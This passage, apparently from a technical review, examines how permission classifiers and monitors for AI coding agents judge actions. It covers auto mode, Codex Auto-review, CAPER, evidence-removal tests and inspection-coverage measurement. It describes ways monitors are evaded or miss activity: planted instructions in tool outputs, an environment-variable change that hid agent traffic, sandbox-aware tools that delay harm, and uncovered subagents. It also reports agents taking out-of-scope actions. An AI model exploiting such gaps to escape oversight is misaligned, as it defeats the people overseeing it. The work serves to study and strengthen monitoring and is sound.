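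When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent reads its report. This check fails open, so if the classifier is unavailable, the first agent still receives the report, with a note advising it to verify the work. By then the second agent's actions have already run, and each has had its own check, so withholding the report would prevent less harm than blocking a command.

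When a separate filter refuses because of something earlier in the conversation, the agent's command may be harmless. Claude Code now tells the agent that the resulting block is not a judgement that the action is unsafe, and does not count the block towards the limits of three and 20. Older versions counted it and sent the same message as for a genuine block, so an agent might have given up a safe approach that seemed to have been judged dangerous.

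Refusals can also distort a test of the monitor. When Yang and colleagues replaced auto mode's usual classifier model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on 224 authorised actions from another benchmark rose from 23 to 134. A developer who looked only at the miss rate would have mistaken the refusals for better judgement.

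### What users can find out afterwards

When an action doesn't run, the user can see whether the classifier judged it unsafe or gave no verdict. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, an action judged unsafe appears with the line "Denied by auto mode classifier" and usually the name of the rule. An action with no verdict can appear with the dim line "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer".

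Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, from which the user can let the agent retry an action. The list leaves out actions that the classifier couldn't judge because a filter refused its request or its reply was unreadable, so someone who reads only the list may not realise that the classifier has been failing.

A user has to do more work to find out whether the classifier examined an action that ran. A user who knows the rules can infer that an ordinary edit to a project file skipped the classifier. For a shell command, the user can start the session with a debug log and search it for "classifier_request_started", a method Anthropic gives for checking which model the classifier used. If the line is missing, the action may have skipped the check, or Anthropic's server may have checked it. The user has to look up a separate status setting to learn whether server checking is on.

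Logs kept for a company's own records could make this clearer by listing the source of each decision. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, describes a log field for this purpose. The field's six values cover settings, the customer's own scripts and the user's choices, but none is for a classifier's verdict.

### Commands whose target is unknown

Claude Code's permission classifier can sometimes detect that it lacks the evidence to judge a command. Suppose an agent wants to run `rm -rf "$OLD"`, which deletes whatever folder the variable OLD names. If no earlier text that the classifier can read sets OLD, then under the default rules the classifier should block the command. The agent can then look up the folder's name and resubmit the command with the name written out, which supplies the missing evidence without the user having to do anything.

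Claude Code handles the command from the earlier discussion of soundness, `rm -r "$(cat target.txt)"`, in a similar way. When only the output of another command determines what `rm` will delete, Claude Code treats the deletion like an attempt to remove the user's home folder. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before Claude Code denies the deletion. The recommended fix is to run the inner command first and then delete the path it prints. This also ensures that if another program changes `target.txt` between the check and the deletion, the change doesn't affect what is deleted.

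Claude Code shows the warning "Dangerous rm operation not ruled out" when the shell might interpret a command differently from Claude Code, so that a deletion could be hidden in a part Claude Code hasn't checked. The warning means that Claude Code could not exclude a dangerous deletion, not that it found one, which is close to what "open" means in SARIF. Claude Code won't run the command without the user's approval.

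The default is more lenient for other unknowns. The classifier treats a code repository as private unless its address, its name or something else in the classifier's input suggests it is public. According to Anthropic, a command that looks up whether the repository is public may not help, because in many sessions the classifier receives the command but not its output. If the repository is actually public, the agent might publish confidential code. Asking about every repository would be tiresome, but software can look up whether a repository is public before the classifier decides.

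### Fetching facts before judging

Before a command that could discard changes not yet recorded in a project's history, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself to check for such changes and tells the classifier whether there are any. The same deletion command might be harmless in a project without them but destroy a day's work in another, so this information can change the correct verdict.

The check also gives an attacker little opportunity for manipulation. Claude Code, not the agent, runs it and passes on only a few facts about the state of the files, which leaves no room for the persuasive instructions a planted web page could contain.

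Even a simple check like this can miss new files, because Git has a setting that hides them from the status report. A project with that setting might look clean when it isn't. Claude Code reports new files regardless of the setting.

In Anthropic's account of making auto mode the default, checks of this kind were part of the response to synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed and inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including the state of the project's files, whether the repository was public, and rules for handling data. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

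That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so a separate set that Anthropic never received is better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the gain came from the fetched facts and how much from the new rules.

Users can give the classifier additional facts through a script that attaches notes to tool results. The classifier reads these notes even though it doesn't read the results. In the cluster example, a company's script could look up who owns job abc123 and add only the owner's name. The company would have to make sure that the script didn't copy text an attacker could write.

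### Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review, the permission checker in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, receives more evidence than the checker in auto mode. Yang and colleagues report that it reads truncated tool outputs and can run read-only queries. In the cluster example, it could read the job list the agent had retrieved or look up the owner of abc123 itself. The checker in Qwen Code, a third coding agent, reads no tool outputs, like the one in auto mode.

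Auto-review has more evidence, but it doesn't necessarily examine more actions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Shall We Approve?* that by default it reviews only requests that leave the workspace, the area where Codex lets the agent work freely. A command that deletes the project's source code might therefore run without review, whereas auto mode would normally send that command to its classifier.

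Codex's Auto-review rates each action on how well the user authorised it and how much damage it could do. When Yang and colleagues set Codex to review every command that changed something, it approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions from AmPermBench. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24, but those actions came from a different agent, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Across all the checkers, most of the missed actions broke limits that were not stated in the request or the tool outputs.

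When the researchers added those limits to the requests, Auto-review recognised most of the violations but didn't always block them. It rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale.

A user who writes "delete only my own files" probably wants the limit to hold for small files too. An approval like this can make sense if the only aim is to minimise expected damage, as in the calculations for a monitor with two thresholds. More evidence wouldn't have changed the result here, because the checker already had the evidence and reached the right conclusion about authorisation.

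Reading tool outputs also exposes a checker to planted instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 such attacks on each system. None succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review. Much of that gap probably comes from the agents themselves, because with no checker the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against the GPT model and 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models. Auto-review therefore stopped many attacks, but the test doesn't show whether reading tool outputs made it easier to fool. OpenAI has since released a new version.

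### Running a command before approving it

Some facts that a permission checker needs are hard to look up in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile. It may delete only the build folder, or it may delete the source code as well. A checker that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

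Wu and colleagues built a system called CAPER that runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses this record into a short report and withholds the command's output from the agent.
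4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report is about 99% smaller than the full record, mainly because CAPER drops routine events such as loading standard software libraries. If a report would still exceed 4 kilobytes, CAPER summarises some details. It always records how many events it observed, included and omitted, and whether the command finished or timed out. The model's instructions also tell it not to treat the absence of an observed network connection or password access as proof of safety. Like the record for cleanup.sh, CAPER keeps the findings separate from what the monitor examined, although its final decision is still only "allow" or "block".

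The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
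| CAPER's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 1.0% |

To predict effects, the model read the command and the files it referred to, then estimated what would happen. This prevented slightly more harm than CAPER did but blocked most of the safe twins, because the predictions remained uncertain without an observed result. Running the command resolved that uncertainty, which is why the largest improvement was the reduction in false blocks.

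On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% of runs ended in harm with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. Part of that gap comes from differences in the surrounding software. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with CAPER, 10.0% of runs ended in harm. They used the same agent and the same checking model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for both systems, which makes the comparison fair, but Anthropic's usual classifier model might have done better.

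The method also needs a capable model to read the report. With a weaker model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, apparently because the model classified some harmful effects as normal.

CAPER adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. A bigger limitation is that it can undo only what happens inside the container. It can't recall an email or restore a record on a remote server, so the network has to stay off while the command runs, or a stand-in has to answer the command's requests. In the cluster example, CAPER could report that the agent tried to contact the cluster, but it couldn't cancel abc123 and then restore it.

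A single trial run can also mislead. A malicious tool could detect the container and avoid doing harm until it runs outside it, or wait a week before doing damage. It could also plant text in the report to influence the model. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to CAPER in these ways.

CAPER covers only shell commands. Wu and colleagues leave file edits to the surrounding software because, they argue, an edit already shows what it will change. That helps only if a monitor reads the edit, and Claude Code's auto mode exempts most edits inside the project from review. Installing CAPER in Claude Code would therefore not have caught the 51 unauthorised edits in AmPermBench that no classifier examined.

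## Whether language-model monitors notice missing evidence

Under its default rules, auto mode should block `rm -rf "$OLD"` when nothing the classifier has read sets OLD. Most gaps in the evidence have no such rule, so if a log omits a query's result or the software truncates a file, a language model has to notice for itself that it lacks something it needs.

### Testing a monitor by removing evidence

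A developer can find out whether a monitor does this by removing evidence on purpose:

1. Collect cases that the monitor judges correctly when it has the full record.
2. In each case, identify the evidence that decides the verdict.
3. Make one copy of the record without that evidence, and a control copy without something of similar length that has no bearing on the verdict.
4. Run the monitor on both copies and count how often it answers "safe", "unsafe" and "cannot tell".

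Suppose an agent is about to run a script called migrate.py, and the record includes the script's text, which shows that it deletes a table of customer orders. If that text is removed, a careful reader can still see that the agent is about to run unknown code, so the right answer is "cannot tell". The control copy keeps the script's text but omits some installation notes that the agent read earlier, so the monitor should still answer "unsafe".

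It helps to pair each harmful case with a matching harmless one, in which migrate.py only renames a column. Once the script's text is removed, the records of the two cases are identical, so a monitor that gives both the same definite answer must be wrong about one of them.

The false assurance rate is the share of cases with decisive evidence removed that the monitor still calls safe. The needless abstention rate is the share of control cases in which it answers "cannot tell". Here are three made-up monitors, each tested on 100 cases:

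| Result | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence removed: "safe" | 70 | 4 | 15 |
| Decisive evidence removed: "unsafe" | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Decisive evidence removed: "cannot tell" | 0 | 95 | 75 |
| Control: correct verdict | 97 | 9 | 90 |
| Control: wrong verdict | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Control: "cannot tell" | 0 | 90 | 8 |
| False assurance rate | 70% | 4% | 15% |
| Needless abstention rate | 0% | 90% | 8% |

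Monitor B has the lowest false assurance rate, but it abstains whenever anything is missing and would send nearly every case to a reviewer. Monitor C is the only one whose answer depends much on whether the missing text matters. A monitor that answered "unsafe" at every gap would score zero on both rates, so the developer should report all the counts.

A test of whether a monitor notices missing evidence is fair only if the deletion leaves a trace, such as a command that runs a script whose text is missing from the record. If someone removes a whole message and renumbers the rest, the record looks complete, and a model that answered "cannot tell" would only be guessing.

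Deleted evidence may also survive elsewhere. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) deleted single facts from notes of medical consultations. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Monitors' verdicts also vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A developer should therefore run each copy several times before attributing a changed verdict to the missing evidence.

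### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have run this test on the permission checker of a deployed coding agent. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) comes closest. It uses records from systems in which three agents forward reports to a fourth, which combines them into a decision that a fifth carries out. These systems have rules for sharing information, such as counting two reports copied from one news story only once. Han ran each task up to the step where a rule applied, then continued it with the rule either working or broken, so the right answer was known.

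A language model then read the records and judged whether they showed a violation. The correct verdict is "supported" if every run that fits the records breaks the rule, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. Removing records only adds to the runs that fit, so it can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but never into its opposite. (A monitor for the backup rule discussed earlier can flip from one definite verdict to the other, because it treats a lost record as an event that never happened.)

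With a generic prompt, the model's answers were often more certain than the records justified. Prompts that spelled out what counted as a violation, and which records could prove one, largely prevented this. On Han's own benchmark, a model with one fixed prompt was tested on 287 pairs where the removed records were irrelevant, and its conclusion stayed the same in all of them. On a workflow that other people had built, its conclusion stayed the same in only 13 of 28 such pairs, though it still answered "unknown" every time the decisive record was missing. The sample is small and the tasks differ, so this result doesn't show how often such prompts fail elsewhere, but it gives developers a good reason to test a monitor on their own records.

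*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) applied the same design to models that investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model requests evidence from a case file, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. The researchers removed either the evidence that supported a conclusion or, as a control, the same number of other items. A model that bases its conclusions on the evidence should close far fewer cases when the supporting evidence is gone.

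| Model | Drop in cases closed, relative to the control | Answers that overstated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 6 points | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 points | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on example investigations | 26 points | 35% |

Gemini closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. Its problem wasn't a lack of knowledge, since it named the right cause in 84% of cases. In one of the 17 cases, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had overseen the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. Gemini wrote that nobody could determine the precise reason for the loss of power, but it still closed the case.

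Bi and colleagues also found that a test built from real cases can reward guessing from a case's source. Most of their aviation and vehicle cases ended undetermined, while most of those from other transport boards ended with a cause. A rule based only on the source of each case reached 83.0% balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on cases that should close and accuracy on cases that should stay open. Likewise, if most of the truncated transcripts in a monitor benchmark came from one product, a monitor could score well by abstaining on that product. Comparing two copies of the same case avoids this problem.

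Two other benchmarks test related problems. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) removes facts from the tool results that an acting agent receives, using matched safe and unsafe cases. In one version the facts stay unavailable, and in another the agent can recover them with an audit query. Tests of monitors that can look things up should also allow such queries, because fetching the missing evidence is usually better than abstaining. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) measures how often a checker labels degraded records as sufficient, but its five standard checkers are fixed rules, and a language-model judge is optional.

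### Noticing that something is absent

To abstain at the right time, a monitor has to notice that evidence is missing and then decline to answer because of it. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and asked which ones were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The scoring measure, F1, penalises both overlooking missing elements and listing elements that were not removed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes, although a simple program that compares the two texts would have found every gap. The three models tested on finding inserted lines instead of removed ones scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

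Fu and colleagues suggest that this has to do with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a missing one. When they put the words "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. That fits the explanation, but the markers also show the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause.

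The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for monitors, which may have to notice a single missing item in a long record. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do much better on the same task.

Fox and colleagues more recently tested a harder version. Their judges read the transcript of a consultation and an AI-written note about it, and looked for errors in the note. The researchers measured how often each judge scored a flawed note below an intact version, which would happen at a rate of 0.5 by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the question or taking votes changed how often the judges raised an alarm, but did not make the alarms useful.

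Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 2.7% of intact notes. Another caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, and neither worked when the note restated the deleted fact elsewhere.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that review lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms of a word. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. These models also added about one wrong answer to each complete list, so reluctance to add answers doesn't explain the low recovery rate. GPT-5.1 initially seemed much better mainly because it added answers more readily, not because it was better at finding the missing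 ones.

This suggests that "Is anything missing?" is a poor question to ask a monitor. It is probably better to list the evidence a "safe" verdict requires and check for each item. For migrate.py, the list would include the command, the script's text and the user's request. Software can do some of these checks without a language model. In the study of office agents described earlier, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed rule to decide whether the records supported a "safe" verdict, and the rule required different evidence for different harms.

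### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prompt includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. For part of the benchmark, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. They also kept the original problems, which makes this part close to an evidence-removal test, although it has no control in which they deleted something irrelevant.

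Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they started from, even on maths and science. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after making up the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found signs that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't report it.

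*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes language models that judged whether evidence supported a claim. The judges could choose a verdict that took neither side, but they did so too rarely. In one version of the task, each judge first had to list the evidence for and against the claim. Most judges usually listed the counterevidence and then ruled as though all the evidence pointed one way.

### Permission checkers without the deciding rule

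Yang and colleagues tested deployed checkers in the opposite direction. They started with requests that lacked the deciding evidence and then added it.

Researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on AmPermBench's deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this restriction. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. When the researchers added the restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

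Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved during the tasks | Approved when checked again | Approved with the rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

Stating the rules also reduced the rate of false blocks from 10–42% to 2% or 3%. Without the rules, the checkers blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions at statistically indistinguishable rates.

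Some of the original approvals were arguably reasonable. A checker can't enforce a rule that nobody has given it, and some real users would have wanted all the old files deleted. Often the best answer was to say "cannot tell" and ask the user, but these checkers can only allow or block.

Yang and colleagues then had nine models judge 227 of the actions under a common procedure, and varied what the models could read. The table shows the miss rate across all the models:

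| What the model read | Original request | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about each target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

The extra information reduced misses only once the rules were stated, which makes sense because a file's owner matters only if the user has limited the task to certain owners. Individual models varied, though. Even with the original requests, the extra information cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. Yang and colleagues also cite Arike and colleagues (2026), *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, for the point that more information doesn't always improve detection.

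The results on cancelled jobs are the closest thing here to a false assurance rate. A command to cancel a job gives only the job's number. A checker given the rules but no tool outputs knows whose jobs the agent may cancel, but often can't tell who owns this one. The checker can see that this information is missing, and a cautious one would block the command. The models approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations under these conditions, compared with 4% when they had tool outputs.

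Stating the rules also helped the agents. In the original runs, 13 to 54 of each agent's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But these rules were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users will leave some rules out, and the study didn't measure how often a checker would have to ask them.

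### When a missing verdict looks like better judgement

Yang and colleagues also sent each product's recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and for Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 of 35. Only Claude Code seemed to improve, because Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request that reached the reasoning stage, as described earlier. These refusals reduced misses but sharply increased false blocks. The researchers also ran a version of the common procedure with one field of that stage's request renamed for Opus 5.5, which suggests that the request's format, rather than the actions, caused the refusals.

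Refusals could distort an evidence-removal test too. If the tester counts them as "cannot tell", a model that refuses every request about a dangerous-looking script will appear very good at noticing missing evidence. The results table should therefore list refusals in a separate row.

### A judge that saw only the start of each reply

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on permitted requests and refuse forbidden ones. A language model then judged whether the agents had refused for the right reason. It could label each refusal as based on the agent's permissions, unrelated to them, or ambiguous.

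In one group of tasks, a verified colleague's document asks for an action that the session may not permit. The judge called 37% of the refusals in this group ambiguous. But the records kept at most 200 characters of each reply, so the judge often couldn't see the agent's reason. The researchers ran these tasks again on nine models, saved the full replies, and had two judges label the same 866 refusals with cut and full text. These are the shares they labelled ambiguous:

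| Judge | What the agent was shown | Cut text | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Permissions | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Permissions and source labels | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Permissions | 58.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Permissions and source labels | 51.7% | 9.8% |

(When agents saw only source labels, which didn't determine the answer in these tasks, Opus's share fell less, from 39.4% to 19.4%.)

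Given a label for uncertainty, both judges used it often when the text was cut and rarely when it was complete, which is encouraging. They weren't perfect, though. Of the 338 refusals in the first row, Opus labelled about 48 "unrelated" from the cut text but only about 28 from the full text, so at least 20 of its definite labels changed once it could read the whole reply.

The missing text also distorted the benchmark's results. One score is the share of task pairs in which an agent acted when it had permission and refused for the right reason when it did not. With permissions and source labels shown, and Haiku as the judge, this score was 24.9% on cut text and 45.9% on full text. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would have thought the agents often refused for bad reasons. The two judges' scores differed by 2.0 to 7.7 points on cut text but by at most 0.5 on full text, where the agents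 had seen their permissions. Disagreement between judges may therefore be a useful sign that a record is incomplete.

The task was in one way easier than a permission checker's, because a reply that stops mid-sentence is plainly incomplete, while a transcript missing one tool result may look normal.

### Why a monitor might call an incomplete record safe

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when the text given to a judge lacks the deciding evidence, the judge has to rely on its general expectations. Most agent actions are harmless, so a monitor's expectations will usually favour "safe". This argument doesn't explain why the monitor gives a verdict at all.

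Monitors fail to report missing evidence partly because of their output format. For example, the guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) can label an action allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, but it has no label for cases it can't decide. The checkers that Yang and colleagues tested have the same limitation, so their approvals don't show whether the models noticed that evidence was missing. Adding a verdict for undecided cases is easy, and Siu and colleagues' judges used one well. But Gemini had the option to leave the plane crash case open and didn't use it, so adding the verdict isn't always enough.

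Training probably explains cases like that one, where a model mentions the gap and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Training on example answers sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. A later stage, which used software to check answers and rewarded correct ones, reduced abstention across the whole benchmark. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing never lowers a model's score. SV-COMP's scoring avoids this by penalising wrong answers heavily.

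Training can also help, as the 26-point drop in Bi and colleagues' study shows, but its effect depends on the reward. When they then rewarded only the decision to close a case or leave it open, balanced accuracy rose from 69.2% to 83.3%, but the model's decisions depended somewhat less on the evidence. When they rewarded conclusions that a judge rated highly, the model stopped closing cases.

A third verdict or a better reward will not help much if the model treats an incomplete record as complete. AbsenceBench and the medical-notes study suggest that models often do this, though neither study used records of agent actions.

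A model may also fail to use evidence that it has. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that read only transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it was also given the complete server logs, it missed the same 12, so being better at noticing missing evidence wouldn't have helped it catch them. With the logs, it also raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, up from none.

A developer who runs the evidence-removal test can tell some of these causes apart by reading the monitor's stated reasons, although these don't always reflect how the model reached its verdict. If the reasons mention the missing script but the verdict is still "safe", the developer could add a third verdict or instruct the monitor to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such an instruction increased abstention without causing many more needless abstentions. If the reasons don't mention the script, the software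 could put a marker wherever it has cut or withheld something. The developer can then rerun the test to see which change lowers the false assurance rate.

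## Measuring how much agent activity goes uninspected

Deliberately removing evidence tests how a monitor handles an incomplete record, but it doesn't measure how many actions never reach the monitor, because those actions don't appear in its logs.

Inspection coverage is the share of agent actions that a monitor examined. The monitor can count the actions it examined, but the total number of actions the agents took has to come from another source.

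In the earlier example, a company's monitor handles 10,000 actions a day and can't inspect 300 of them, so its coverage looks like 97%. But if the logs of the agents' tools show 10,400 actions, then 400 ran without reaching the monitor, and coverage is 9,700 out of 10,400, or about 93%.

### Counting from outside

The most direct method is to match the monitor's log, action by action, against a record that the monitor did not write, such as the operating system's list of programs started or the logs of the services that agents call. Comparing totals isn't enough, because duplicate entries can hide missing ones. If the monitor lost 300 of 10,000 actions but logged 200 others twice, its log would hold 9,900 entries, and comparing totals would give 99% coverage instead of 97%.

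Entries that appear only in the monitor's log are also worth checking, because the independent record may be incomplete or the transcript may list a command that never ran. Matching can't reveal an action that is missing from both records, and such gaps are likely if both records come from the same source, such as the agent's own transcript. The result also depends on what counts as one action, since a single command can run a script that changes hundreds of files.

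Kekatos and colleagues numbered the events from their surveillance robots, so a gap in the numbers reveals a loss without a second record to compare against. The counter needs to be kept where the agent's environment can't affect it. If a container keeps its own counter and then resets to an earlier state, the counter goes back too, and the agent's next actions reuse the lost numbers. Numbering also can't reveal a machine whose events were never numbered.

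When a monitor's regular "still running" signals, called heartbeats, stop arriving, operators can tell that it has crashed or lost its connection. But a monitor that receives no input can keep sending heartbeats. Including the number of actions examined since the last heartbeat helps, because a sudden drop to zero during a busy period is suspicious.

Developers can also send harmless test actions along the same route as real ones. For example, a test script could open a file of fake passwords, which the monitor should flag. If no alert follows, the developers can check the monitor's log to see whether the monitor misjudged the action or never received it.

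METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and Charnock and colleagues describe several in its coverage. Changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitor was much less likely to examine it. The monitoring also missed calls to subagents, which are helpers that do part of an agent's work, and did not cover agents running outside Claude Code. None of these gaps would produce an error message.

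If developers send 299 test actions at random across all agent activity and every one arrives, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of activity goes missing. If they send 2,995 and all arrive, the limit drops to 0.1%. The arithmetic is the same as for error-free verdicts. In practice, developers send tests along the routes they know about, so the result applies only to those routes.

| Method | Gaps it can reveal | Gaps it misses |
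|---|---|---|
| Matching logs | Actions missing from the monitor's log | Actions missing from both logs |
| Numbered events | Events lost on the way to the monitor | Machines outside the numbering scheme; counters that have gone back |
| Heartbeats | A monitor that has stopped or lost its connection | A running monitor that receives nothing |
| Test actions | Broken or misrouted paths | Paths where nobody sends tests |

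All of these methods depend on a list of the places where agents run. If nobody set up monitoring for a group of machines, nobody expects a heartbeat from them or sends test actions there. An agent can't act without a model, so the servers that run a company's models are a good place to start the list. The company can check the monitor's log against the requests those servers handled. This comparison would still miss agents that use another company's model.

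### How much harm a gap could hide

Suppose a monitor inspects a share q of all actions and a share h of those are harmful. Let u be the unknown harm rate among the uninspected actions. The true harm rate is then

H = qh + (1 − q)u

Since u can't be below 0 or above 1, H must lie between two bounds:

qh ≤ H ≤ qh + (1 − q)

If a monitor inspects q = 99.9% of actions and h = 0.01% of those are harmful, then out of a million actions it inspects 999,000, of which about 100 are harmful. Any number of the 1,000 uninspected actions could also be harmful, so the total is between about 100 and 1,100. The upper bound is a rate of about 0.11%, eleven times the observed rate.

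| Coverage | Upper bound when h = 0.01% | Multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.01% | about 1,000 |
| 99% | 1.01% | about 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 99.99% | 0.02% | 2 |

When harm is rare, coverage that seems high can therefore still leave a lot of harm undetected. The upper bound on the harm rate comes close to the observed rate only if the uninspected share is about as small as the harm rate itself.

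The upper bound assumes that every uninspected action is harmful, which is very unlikely in ordinary use. With 99.9% coverage, the true rate of harmful actions would be double the observed rate only if about 10% of uninspected actions were harmful, roughly 1,000 times the rate among inspected actions. As with truncated records, a difference this large is more plausible when the gaps are not random.

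The company can narrow the bounds by reviewing some of the uninspected actions, provided that they left a record. If reviewers check a random sample of 299 and correctly find no harm, they can be 95% confident that u is below about 1%. The upper bound then falls from 0.11% to about 0.011%, barely above the observed rate. The outside count makes this possible because reviewers need a list of the uninspected actions to draw a random sample.

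The bounds depend on h being correct. If the monitor misses some of the harmful actions it examines, h is too low and both bounds should be higher. The bounds also weight every action equally, so deleting a temporary file and breaking into another company each count as one harmful action.

### Does a small gap grow with every action?

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that a small gap soon becomes a large one. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which an agent can affect the world. McCann gives the probability that at least one of n actions falls in the gap as

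1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each action independently has a 99% chance of being inspected, the chance that at least one goes uninspected is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. Since agents often take thousands of actions in one task, McCann concludes that 99% coverage is inadequate for them.

The arithmetic is right, but uninspected actions usually aren't harmful. If 0.2% of both inspected and uninspected actions are harmful, the chance that 1,000 actions include at least one that is both harmful and uninspected is about 2%. McCann also infers the share of actions from the share of possible routes, but an agent might use an uncovered route for half its work or never use it.

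A bigger problem is the assumption, which McCann states, that the actions are independent. The formula gives every action its own 1% chance of going uninspected, whatever happened to the one before. Real gaps tend to come in blocks, because developers exempt a whole tool, team or type of work. Here are two companies that each run 1,000 sessions of 100 actions, with 99% coverage:

| | Gaps scattered at random | Gaps confined to ten sessions |
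|---|---|---|
| Uninspected actions | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions with at least one uninspected action | about 634 | 10 |
| Chance that the monitor sees no step of a 20-step attack in one session | practically zero | 1% |

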